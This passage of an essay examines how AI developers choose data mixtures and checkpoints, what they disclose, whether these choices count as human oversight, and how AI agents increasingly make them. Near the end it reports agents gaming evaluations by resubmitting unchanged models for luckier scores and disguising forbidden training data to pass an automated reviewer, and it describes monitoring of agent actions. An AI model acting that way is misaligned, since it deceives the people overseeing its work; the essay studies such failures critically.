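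Verma's own mishaps show why the details matter. In one experiment, a small draft model proposed text for a larger model to accept or reject, which can speed up generation. The acceptance rate was about 0.283, but it fell to about 0.0005 when the same models ran on a later software version. Verma could not fully recover the first run's settings, so the cause remains uncertain. In another case, a run's label gave the number format Verma had planned to use, but the hardware didn't support that format and the run had used a different one.

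The manifest also has a field that marks a result as current, historical or retracted. Verma had reported, from a single seed, that a model trained in an ordinary 16-bit format beat one trained in a compressed format by 6.7 points on a mathematics test. Over four seeds, the compressed version averaged 52.5 percent and the 16-bit version 50.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the field, a colleague might keep citing the old figure.

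Failed runs should be recorded too. Verma made six attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. In the first, the model's responses shrank to about four tokens. The second attempt prevented that collapse, the fourth produced the first stable reward, and the fifth collapsed again on a larger set of problems. The sixth remained stable but stopped improving. A report on the sixth run alone wouldn't show which settings had fixed which fault.

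To decide whether a checkpoint can move to the next stage, Verma uses promotion gates, which are conditions set before the run starts. They include:

- The checkpoint beats the starting model on held-out questions by more than the variation between seeds could explain.
- The test has at least 500 questions, and the same script scores both models.
- Responses still earn varied rewards, so the model has something to learn from.
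- The model has not drifted further from its starting point than earlier stable runs did.
- No more than about 5 percent of outputs have formatting errors.

In one of these gates, Verma used to treat low entropy, meaning that the model concentrates its probability on a few continuations, as a sign of collapse. But some runs kept improving despite low entropy, so it now blocks promotion only when rewards have also stopped varying and held-out scores have stopped rising. Teams should expect to revise their rules like this, but they should do it between decisions and record the change.

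Verma says gates provide "a reproducible answer instead of a vibe", but a team that uses them still needs a gate for testers' objections. OpenAI's April 2025 update did well on the company's formal measures, so automated gates based on those measures would have passed it. Verma's manifest template also has no field for rejected candidates, the person who decided or the reason. A colleague could use the manifest to help reproduce a checkpoint's score, but not to find out why the team kept that checkpoint.

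### What open developers publish

The Allen Institute for AI publishes far more than most developers. For Olmo 3, it released the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can test many of the models the team passed over, which they couldn't do with only a written record.

*Olmo 3* also reports unsuccessful mixtures. While developing the preference data, the team started from a roughly even mix of subjects, then tried removing some subjects and adding more of others. The even mix averaged 54.3 on nine benchmarks. Removing the mathematics prompts raised the average slightly, to 54.4, and adding more code prompts lowered a coding score from 68.5 to 51.7. The team concluded that the best share for each subject is hard to work out systematically, because prompts on one subject often affect performance on another.

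The team also published what its filters removed. It deleted responses in which at least 5 percent of the characters were Chinese, which removed 5.6 percent of the examples in the main multilingual collection but only 0.04 percent of those in the largest reasoning collection. Readers who think the filter was a mistake can use these figures to see where it had the most effect.

The vibe tests are much harder to examine. *Olmo 3* describes how the tests helped the team choose between checkpoints. But its account of fine-tuning and preference training for the reasoning model doesn't explain how staff weighed the answers, and neither do the appendices on training settings, data and general evaluation. An outsider with the checkpoints could repeat the benchmarks and still not know what kinds of answers would lead staff to reject a model.

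In a tongue-in-cheek passage on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, the team admits that it doesn't love the style of the models that score highest. It says it is still "incentivized to maximize the benchmark" because a small laboratory benefits from the attention. A more polished document would probably have left out this motive, which helps explain why a team might train a model to write in a way its own staff dislike.

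In its playbook on SmolLM3, Hugging Face complains that published research covers only what worked, and it discloses several of its own failures. For example, the team restarted its main training run after 1 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the planned total. The playbook also sets a rule against changing a recipe without testing that the change helps. A change passes if it improves a target ability, or if it brings another benefit, such as speed, without hurting performance beyond acceptable limits. Those limits need to be recorded too, since a team that chooses them after seeing the results can justify almost any change.

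### What closed developers publish

System cards from the largest AI companies occasionally disclose a training decision, as Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 did with the missing dataset. But these disclosures are scattered through long documents about risk, and readers can't tell how many similar episodes the company left out.

Outsiders often learn about rejected candidates in other ways. The public knows that OpenAI built many versions of GPT-4o before the April 2025 release because employees told the New York Times. OpenAI did explain why it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, chief executive Sam Altman described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business. If so, OpenAI has probably rejected other candidates without announcing it.

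The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that rates developers on a 100-point scale, gave 13 companies an average of 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. The scores cover many subjects besides post-training, including energy use and the effects of a model after release, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a company explains how it chose its checkpoint. The drop in the average still suggests that voluntary disclosure isn't improving.

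### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a decision record. Under Annex XI, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model must document how the model was trained, including "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and what the model is designed to optimise for. A voluntary Code of Practice provides a form for this information. The Act also requires a public summary of the training data.

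| Document | What it covers | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XI documentation | Training methods, key design choices and the reasons for them, data, computing power | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Model Documentation Form | Much the same, in a standard format | The same authorities, with some parts for companies that build on the model |
| Summary of training content | Main datasets and other sources | Everyone |

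Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand the documentation, evaluate models itself, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect trade secrets.

The Act doesn't define a "key" design choice. Using AI feedback instead of human labels would surely count, and a reward based on users' ratings probably would too. It's less clear that choosing candidate 83 over candidate 112 would. A company could describe its method in general terms without mentioning the candidates it rejected, and an official who didn't know about them wouldn't know to ask. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the Annex XI duty unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

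That summary contains little about training decisions. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), for example, names the main pretraining datasets, gives their total size, and states that the company used no private data or conversations with users. It names the post-training collection, SmolTalk2, but gives no shares for the datasets inside it, no learning rate and no explanation of how the team chose a checkpoint. Hugging Face could have doubled the share of role-play in the mixture without having to change the summary. The document also names one of Alibaba's Qwen models as a source of generated text but mistakenly links to a related model that can't generate text.

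Hugging Face seems to have filled in the template in good faith, and it published the missing details elsewhere. A company that published only the summary would disclose almost nothing about how it trained its model to behave.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills more than 50 people, and to report on new frontier models when they release them. It doesn't require them to disclose data mixtures or how many candidate checkpoints they compared. The choice of checkpoint matters under this law mainly when it affects a catastrophic risk, so a company could choose a more flattering model without having to explain why.

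OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The framework's risk assessments cover models that the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might evade oversight. They would usually not cover a candidate model that staff reject in testing.

### The case against full disclosure

Companies have some good reasons to keep decision records private. A data mixture can take months of expensive experiments to find, and a rival could copy the published proportions for free. Informal test questions, if published, would soon become useless as tests because they would end up in the training data of later models.

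Disclosure could also help attackers. Chang, Kuo and colleagues found that models descended from the same pretrained model tend to fail on the same jailbreaks. If a company disclosed exactly which attacks led it to reject one candidate, attackers might be able to use them against the candidate it released.

The time it takes to keep records is a weaker objection. Spending ten minutes writing about each of 150 candidates would take 25 hours, but software can log all their scores, and staff need to write only about the finalists and any departures from the rule.

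A more serious worry is that staff who expect a regulator or an opposing lawyer to read the record may leave out their doubts and voice them only in conversation. The company's record would then be tidy but lack the most useful information.

A common reply is that auditors could see what the public doesn't. This addresses concerns about trade secrets and attackers well, since an auditor can examine the data mixture and the failed tests under a duty of confidentiality, then publish only a conclusion. It helps less with selective records, because an auditor who relies on the company's list of decisions won't see any that the company left out.

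Auditors can reduce this problem by picking a random sample of training runs from the computing cluster's logs, which show every large run, and asking for the record of each. If staff had failed to record 20 percent of their decisions, a sample of ten would include at least one gap 89 percent of the time. The company could also give the auditor a hash of each selection rule before testing begins. The hash reveals nothing about the rule, but the auditor can use it to confirm that a rule the company produces later is unchanged. The auditor would have to insist on one hash per decision, because otherwise the company could submit hashes of several rules and later reveal whichever rule suited the result.

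None of this makes staff write honestly, but a company can encourage honesty by treating recorded doubts as an ordinary part of the work and never punishing someone for an objection that turns out to be wrong.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case goes further than a record because it must justify a conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, and developers have mostly discussed them as something to write before release.

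On 28 September 2026, the day the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public, OpenAI proposed using safety cases earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

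OpenAI's proposal covers some of the choices that researchers usually make informally. According to 卜's report on a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation should explain how staff and automated tools reviewed the training data, how they adjusted the graders that assign rewards, and whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. It should also cover the barriers that contain the model and the systems that monitor it. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

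Another staff member would then look for flaws in the argument, assess the risk independently and write a dissent report, to which the training team would have to reply. Senior leaders in research and safety would review the case, and each could veto the run. Doubts like those of the GPT-4o testers would then be formally recorded, but only if the report's writer had talked to the testers. The company would also keep tamper-proof transcripts of what its models do in training and testing, and give auditors enough access to check the case.

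A safety case can still mislead readers if it cites an alignment test that the model passed but omits earlier versions of the model that failed it. The documentation should therefore list those versions and their results, just as the entry for the customer-service assistant lists all 26 candidates.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that the proposal would be enough but thinks it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. By 18 November, the company had made some progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves open how often the group will.

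People outside the company would still learn the reasoning behind a run mainly when it had gone wrong. In 卜's account, internal oversight bodies and auditors can read the safety cases, while the public receives the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

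## Whether these decisions amount to human oversight

A company could document every checkpoint it rejected and still have chosen its model for reasons unrelated to protecting people. Good records help outsiders judge whether staff oversaw a model, but they don't settle what counts as oversight. Most writers on the subject have in mind people who supervise a system in use, such as a doctor who checks a program's diagnoses. Their tests for oversight need some adjustment before they fit people who train a model.

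### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person has:

- causal power: the person can change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it;
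- self-control: the person can decide on that action and carry it out, which takes attention and a clear head;
- fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their proper weight.

Someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving cars lacks causal power if the stop button is broken or if colleagues ignore the supervisor's actions by default. Sterz and colleagues call the supervisor's choices in such cases "pseudo-options". The supervisor lacks self-control if the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.

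On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for what happens. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Someone who chooses a model for hundreds of millions of people should presumably know more about it than someone who chooses one to sort office email.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed an earlier two-part test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with weapons and self-driving cars among their main examples. The first part, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires an outcome to be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it.

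This test suits training decisions because it explicitly includes designers. SmolLM3 failed on tracking when it ignored its system messages, because the model didn't do what its developers had good reason to want, even though they were fully in charge. OpenAI's April 2025 update raises a problem with tracing, because if several people each make a change that looks harmless alone, perhaps nobody understands the combined effect.

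*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, since they trust wrong outputs and override right ones. The promise of oversight can also make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and the person nominally in charge then takes the blame when it fails. Green wants institutions to show that their oversight works before they rely on it, and to submit that evidence to public review.

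AI developers offer informal testing as a safeguard but haven't met that standard, since none has published how often its testers catch serious faults.

### What Article 14 covers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It requires companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. In the text that Sterz and colleagues quote, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it.

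Sterz and colleagues find three of their four conditions in this list. The fourth, fitting intentions, has little direct equivalent because the law regulates people's actions rather than their motives. This gap matters for AI developers because their commercial interests are an obvious reason to doubt their oversight.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't cover the decisions that researchers make in training. It would allow a recruiter to reject a hiring tool's ranking of applicants, but it gives the recruiter no say in which checkpoint the tool runs on. The article also applies only to high-risk systems, and a general assistant doesn't become high-risk merely because many people use it. The Act's separate documentation duties are more relevant to training decisions, but they require a company to explain its choices to officials, not to give anyone the power to overrule those choices.

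Article 14 doesn't apply yet, even to high-risk systems. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

### When a training decision is oversight

Sterz and colleagues define oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence the system. They add that engineering decisions aren't part of oversight, even if the overseer makes them. Choosing a learning rate would then seem not to count as oversight. But they also list adjusting a system's parameters as one way an overseer can intervene, and they say their four conditions can apply to many roles in AI development.

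The sensible way to reconcile these statements is to consider each decision's purpose. A researcher who keeps one checkpoint because it scores a point higher in mathematics is doing engineering. If the same researcher rejects it because it endorses users' dangerous plans, that is oversight, although both decisions are checkpoint selection. By this standard, OpenAI was overseeing its model when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authority, while most learning-rate sweeps are engineering.

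The table rates the main decisions against the four conditions. The ratings are judgments about a typical large developer, and a particular company could do better or worse.

| Decision | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | High: the data affects everything the model learns in that stage. | Low: staff can try few mixtures, and mostly test them for skills. | High: staff have weeks to decide and can revise the mixture. | Mixed: staff mainly want better scores, though they add some data for safety. |
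| Hyperparameters | Medium: settings can change a model a lot, but staff can't aim them at one fault. | Low: staff see the effect on benchmarks but little of the effect on character. | Medium: staff may have to end a run early when computing power runs short. | Low: few people set a learning rate with users' safety in mind. |
| Checkpoint | Medium: staff can reject any candidate, but the others may share its faults. | Medium: staff can compare candidates directly, but small gaps are often noise. | Medium: without a rule set beforehand, staff can drift towards a favourite. | Mixed: the people who choose have usually built the candidates. |
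| Informal testing | Low: testers can object, but others can overrule them. | Medium: conversation reveals unmeasured faults but misses most rare ones. | Medium: attention fades over an afternoon of reading. | High: the testers' job is to find problems. |
| Release | High: one refusal keeps the model from every user. | Medium: decision-makers can ask for any result but have time to read few conversations. | Medium: they can take their time unless the company has promised a date. | Mixed: they answer for growth as well as safety. |

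Nobody in the table meets all four conditions to a high degree. The testers have the best intentions but the least power, while the people who decide on release have great power but rely on others for information. Oversight at a developer therefore requires several people to work together, and it fails if information gets lost between them.

Suppose testers notice 60 percent of serious faults, describe 70 percent of those clearly enough for others to act on, and persuade the decision-makers half the time. The company then stops

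0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21

or about one serious fault in five, although no single step looks hopeless. If the decision-makers acted on every clear warning, the share would double to 42 percent without any improvement in the testing. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility, but they leave out group responsibility for simplicity, and this sort of divided work is where a developer would most need an account of it.

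### What a few informed people can do

Researchers who choose between models can help more people with a single decision than people who supervise a finished system can. A bank employee who reverses an algorithm's decision helps one applicant. When Anthropic's staff noticed that they had left a dataset out of Claude Opus 4's training and put it back, they protected everyone who later used the model. They also acted before release, when a fault is easiest to fix and hasn't yet hurt anyone.

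Experienced staff can also notice things they couldn't have specified in advance. Hugging Face staff noticed that their model responded to greetings with equations, which no benchmark had shown. Bowman read transcripts and found two saboteurs that the average scores hadn't clearly exposed. Sterz and colleagues think the research on oversight is mixed overall, but they cite studies in which people caught automated systems' errors.

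Automation bias may also be less of a danger here than in the cases Green had in mind. It is strongest when people watch a reliable system produce a long stream of mostly correct outputs, because it then becomes rational to pay attention to something else. A team that decides on a release only a few times a year isn't in that position, and it can spend days on each decision.

### Doubts about developers as overseers

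The people who choose a model are usually the people who made it, which creates a conflict of interest. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring. A manager whose job is to invite the best candidates must also correct for unfairness in the hiring software, and can only do so by inviting people who look less suitable, so the manager has a reason to do one of the two jobs badly. A researcher who has spent three months on a training run is in the same position when asked to find grounds for rejecting the result.

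Developers know where to look because they know what changed in the last round of training, and an outsider with no stake in the model would take months to learn as much. This is the usual argument for leaving the final decision to developers, but it only supports consulting them. OpenAI's proposal for safety cases separates the roles by having someone else write a dissent report. This would help counter a researcher's attachment to a run, though the dissenter would still work for a company that wants to release the model.

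*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends the four conditions with ideas about job design. It acknowledges that designers may not be able to prevent bad oversight by people with conflicting interests, though it suggests that satisfying, motivating work could make good intentions more likely. That may be true for a bored supervisor, but a researcher who wants a launch to succeed is already motivated.

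Commercial pressure can improve these decisions as well as distort them, since a bad model embarrasses the company that releases it. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days because users mocked it. But users only push back against faults they notice and dislike. The same users had preferred that model in the A/B tests, and a milder form of the flattery might have lasted for years. When users enjoy a fault, pressure from them is a poor substitute for the right intentions.

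Critics can also point out that testers see little of a model's behaviour. Fifty conversations are a tiny fraction of the millions that follow release. Sterz and colleagues would answer that an overseer doesn't need perfect knowledge, only enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight. This answer works well for known risks, because a tester who suspects flattery can look for it directly, but less well for risks nobody has thought of. An English-speaking tester, for example, could talk to Claude for a month without learning that it is warmer in Hindi.

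The remaining complaints, that the people making these choices leave no record and that managers can overrule them, are about how companies are run. Both are fair descriptions of OpenAI in April 2025, but a company could fix these problems within weeks. Sterz and colleagues warn that if people must file a report whenever they override a system, they may stop overriding it. Similarly, a developer that demands a written justification only from those who object to a release gives them a reason to keep quiet. It would do better to ask everyone involved for a written reason, whether they approve or object.

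Companies could also change the order of testing. Sterz and colleagues describe evidence that people who see a machine's verdict first tend to notice whatever agrees with it. If staff shortlist checkpoints by benchmark score, as the Olmo team did, a tester who knows which one scored highest may judge its answers more generously. The team could keep that order but hide the scores until each tester has written down a verdict.

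These objections show that developers often oversee their models badly, but don't rule out counting training decisions as oversight. The objection about interests is the strongest because better tests and records wouldn't resolve it.

### Whether annotators did it better

If researchers make poor overseers, someone might regret that AI feedback replaced paid annotators. There were many annotators, most had no stake in any particular model, and they recorded a preference for every pair of responses.

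Annotators, however, hardly qualified as overseers under the four conditions. An annotator saw two responses at a time, usually never saw the finished model, and couldn't stop anything. Annotators also applied a standard the researchers had set. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in their 2022 paper that the contractors' labels reflected instructions the researchers had written. In Anthropic's constitutional experiments, changing the workers' instructions about evasive responses probably shifted the comparison in favour of the new assistant.

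Using more annotators reduces random errors but not errors caused by a shared bias. If five annotators judge each pair, and each independently picks the better response 70 percent of the time, the majority will be right 84 percent of the time. But if the instructions reward confident answers, so that on medical questions each annotator picks the worse response 70 percent of the time, the majority will be wrong on those questions 84 percent of the time, and adding annotators will increase the error rate.

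Annotators mainly supplied evidence, and researchers decided what to ask and what to do with the results. A company that replaces annotators with a model loses a useful source of outside information. An annotator might complain that an instruction makes no sense, for example, or a few thousand annotators might disagree about a response. The change doesn't reduce oversight, though, because annotators had no power to oversee the company.

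### Speaking for the public

A researcher might satisfy all four conditions and still have no right to decide. Some choices in training are about contested values rather than technical questions, such as whether a model should be blunt with someone who is grieving. The Olmo team filtered out what it considered Chinese political values, and Anthropic decided that Claude should express uncertainty about whether it is sentient.

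A small team can easily leave out a common view. Suppose a fifth of the public holds a certain opinion about how frank a model should be. If five people chosen at random made the decision, the chance that none of them held that opinion would be 33 percent (0.8⁵). AI researchers aren't a random sample, so for some opinions the chance is surely much higher.

Researchers' expertise is a good reason to let them set hyperparameters such as the learning rate without a user vote, just as engineers design an aircraft's wings without a passenger vote. But knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone an authority on how warm or political it should be. Another defence is that people can switch to another company's model, but they can't see the rejected candidates or most of the differences between the models on offer. Their choice is therefore weak evidence of whether they accept how a developer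 made these decisions.

Asking the public directly is difficult. In Anthropic's collective constitution experiment, members of the public helped write the rules, but producing a usable model also depended on a data weight that the researchers set. It's hard to see how the participants could have voted sensibly on that weight.

It would be better for people outside the company to set limits on a model's behaviour and for researchers to decide how to meet them. A limit might require that a model endorse no more than 5 of 100 dangerous plans in a test that the company doesn't control. Researchers could then pick any data mixture and any checkpoint that passes. They would still make the many decisions that the limits don't cover, but the public would have settled the questions it cared about most.

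Outsiders would also need a way to check. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own employees. This could give the evaluators most of the knowledge they need, but they would have causal power only if the company also agreed to let them delay a release.

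### How much AI now decides

AI agents increasingly make some of these decisions, which the argument so far has assumed people make. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

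The figure calls for some caution because, as Anthropic notes, its own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. The index would be inflated if a model overestimated its own contribution, or if staff wrote more about the work they hand to Claude than about other work. The total also combines very different tasks. The percentage would be the same whether Claude led a quarter of the work by writing code that nobody would call a decision or by choosing data mixtures.

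The index also doesn't measure how well people supervise. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how automation affects oversight as well as the extent of automation, because people's ability to oversee the research may not keep pace. Anthropic's own figures, reported by Mint, suggest that keeping pace is difficult. About 30,000 agents were at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor screened each action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. People read about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, and a model's judgment largely determined which ones.

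The abilities behind this shift have grown quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a benchmark that requires a model to rerun a published paper's code and reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents much of the post-training process described in earlier sections. For each of ten faults, such as sycophancy, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read what the others had tried, proposed a training method, and trained a small model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the model, and the agent tried again.

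People still chose the faults, the benchmarks and the scoring rule, and these choices had a large effect. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, so raising a model from 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 closed a quarter of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. Under this rule, a method that closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 40 percent, and it loses to a method that closes 30 percent on all three. The researchers had therefore decided in advance to value a broad improvement over a larger but uneven one.

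The agents did well within those limits. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and because the agents' result was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. But starting from a human idea didn't help the agents. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so companies will be tempted to delegate even if the agents are somewhat worse.

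The agents sometimes cheated. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which accurately describes the selection bias it was trying to exploit. Others disguised forbidden training data so that the automated reviewer would approve it. None of the methods that the researchers reported as best came from cheating. However, the true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4 percent, because Opus 4.8, which confirmed the flagged cases, is the same kind of model as the agents.

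In one respect, the agents kept better records than many human teams. Each had to describe its method before seeing any results, and the system locked the description so nobody could change it afterwards.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early checkpoint of the stronger Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The trial shows that an agent can already make choices about a leading model's character that Anthropic's staff used to make. It doesn't show that an agent could replace Anthropic's usual process, because Sonnet 5 had been improving the model against the same kind of automated audit that produced the score, and the checkpoint had already had some alignment training.

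Chen and colleagues point out that agents can't work on fixing a fault that no benchmark measures, even with more computing power. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. This arrangement would make informal testing more important, since conversation is one of the main ways people discover faults nobody has measured.

### An agent that chose on a gap of two tasks

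*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents could improve a small model with little human direction. Despite the name, it involved no vibe testing. Six AI agents each received the same 9-billion-parameter base model, a stock of training data, eight GPUs and a limit of 16 or 24 hours per task. They could change the data and the training, and for some tasks the harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools. After each change, they could request a validation score. At the end, each agent picked one version, and a separate program tested it once on new problems.

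Every agent improved the model, raising its average score on five tasks from 22.7 percent to between 31 and 38 percent, but a version that people had post-trained reached 47.3 percent. The agents mostly filtered data and adjusted hyperparameters, so they made the same sorts of decisions as human researchers.

They also made the same sorts of mistakes. On tasks that involve typing commands into a terminal, the agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained two versions that each solved 10 of 50 validation problems. It merged them with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and kept the merged version because it solved 12.

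A gap of two problems is well within sampling error. If the merge and one of the originals had different results on only six of the 50 problems, a gap of at least two would appear 69 percent of the time even if the models were equally good. A neighbouring merge, with weights of 0.30 and 0.70, solved only 5. Either the scores were very noisy or the merge was sensitive to small changes in the weights, and both are reasons to distrust its score of 12. The agent could have run the test again, since the rules set no limit on validation requests, although each one used up some of its time. On the final test the merge scored 13.5 percent, compared with 8.9 for the untrained model. That confirms that the training helped, but nobody ran the final test on the two originals, so it's unknown whether merging them helped.

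Another agent, running on Kimi-K3, made an even clearer error of this kind on software repairs. It preferred a new model that solved 63 of 150 problems to the old one, which solved 60. The new model solved 20 problems that the old one missed, and the old one solved 17 that the new one missed. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about three times in four.

More generally, the validation scores predicted the final test results poorly. The agent running on GPT-6 Astra had the highest validation score outright on three of the five tasks but came first on only one of them in the final test. Human teams also base choices on too few questions, as Verma's did, so none of this shows that agents are worse than people. But Verma later ran a larger test and published the correction, whereas an agent may make such a choice in the middle of a 24-hour run without anyone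 knowing.

People are still needed to find bugs that don't affect scores. The agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol meant to continue training from a saved model, but a wrong file path made the run start from random weights. It repeated the mistake in three separate attempts. The resulting model solved 0 of 50 problems, and the score rose to 12 once the agent corrected the path. A score of zero is an obvious sign of a problem, but the bug that emptied SmolLM3's system messages left the scores unchanged, so an agent guided only by scores would have had no reason to look for it.

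### Keeping the decision in human hands

Suppose an agent reports to the head of post-training, "Merge selected, 12 of 50," and she approves it. She has the authority to refuse, so she formally has causal power. But she doesn't know how many versions the agent tried or that a nearly identical merge solved only 5, and the agent gives her no alternative to consider. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, she lacks epistemic access, and the agent has made the decision she approves.

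To make the decision her own, the researcher has to decide before the agent starts which behaviours matter, how much each one counts and what result would rule a model out. If she leaves these open, the agent will maximise whatever average it has, and so make the trade-offs without anyone having thought about them. She also keeps at least one test hidden from the agent.

When the agent has finished, the researcher looks at every candidate it considered, including the failures, along with the likely error in each score. In this case she would ask for a retest on 500 shared problems, which would probably show a real gap of 4 percentage points if the two models agreed on 90 percent of the problems. She talks to the finalists, or has testers do it, and writes down an opinion before reading the agent's recommendation. Then she gives a reason for her choice other than that the agent recommended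 it.

She must also be able to say no with consequences she can accept. If the launch is tomorrow and the agent has prepared only one model, she can hardly refuse. Keeping the current model available and leaving a few days between the recommendation and the launch would make refusal a real option.

Nobody could do all this for every choice. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 1,601 methods the automated researchers proposed would take about 400 hours. A researcher can safely let an agent sweep over learning rates if she checks the resulting models. The decisions for her to keep are those that set the aims or release a model to users, because a mistake in either affects everyone and later checks may not catch it.

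Green's demand for evidence also applies to the researcher who approves the agent's recommendations. The company could occasionally give her a recommendation with a planted flaw, such as a winner chosen because of a meaningless difference in scores or a model that flatters users in one language. If she caught 6 of 20 planted flaws, her detection rate would be about 30 percent, with a plausible range of 12 to 54 percent, and the company would know that it was too low to rely on. Without such a test, if she approved every recommendation for a year, nobody could tell whether the agent had been right each time or she had stopped checking.
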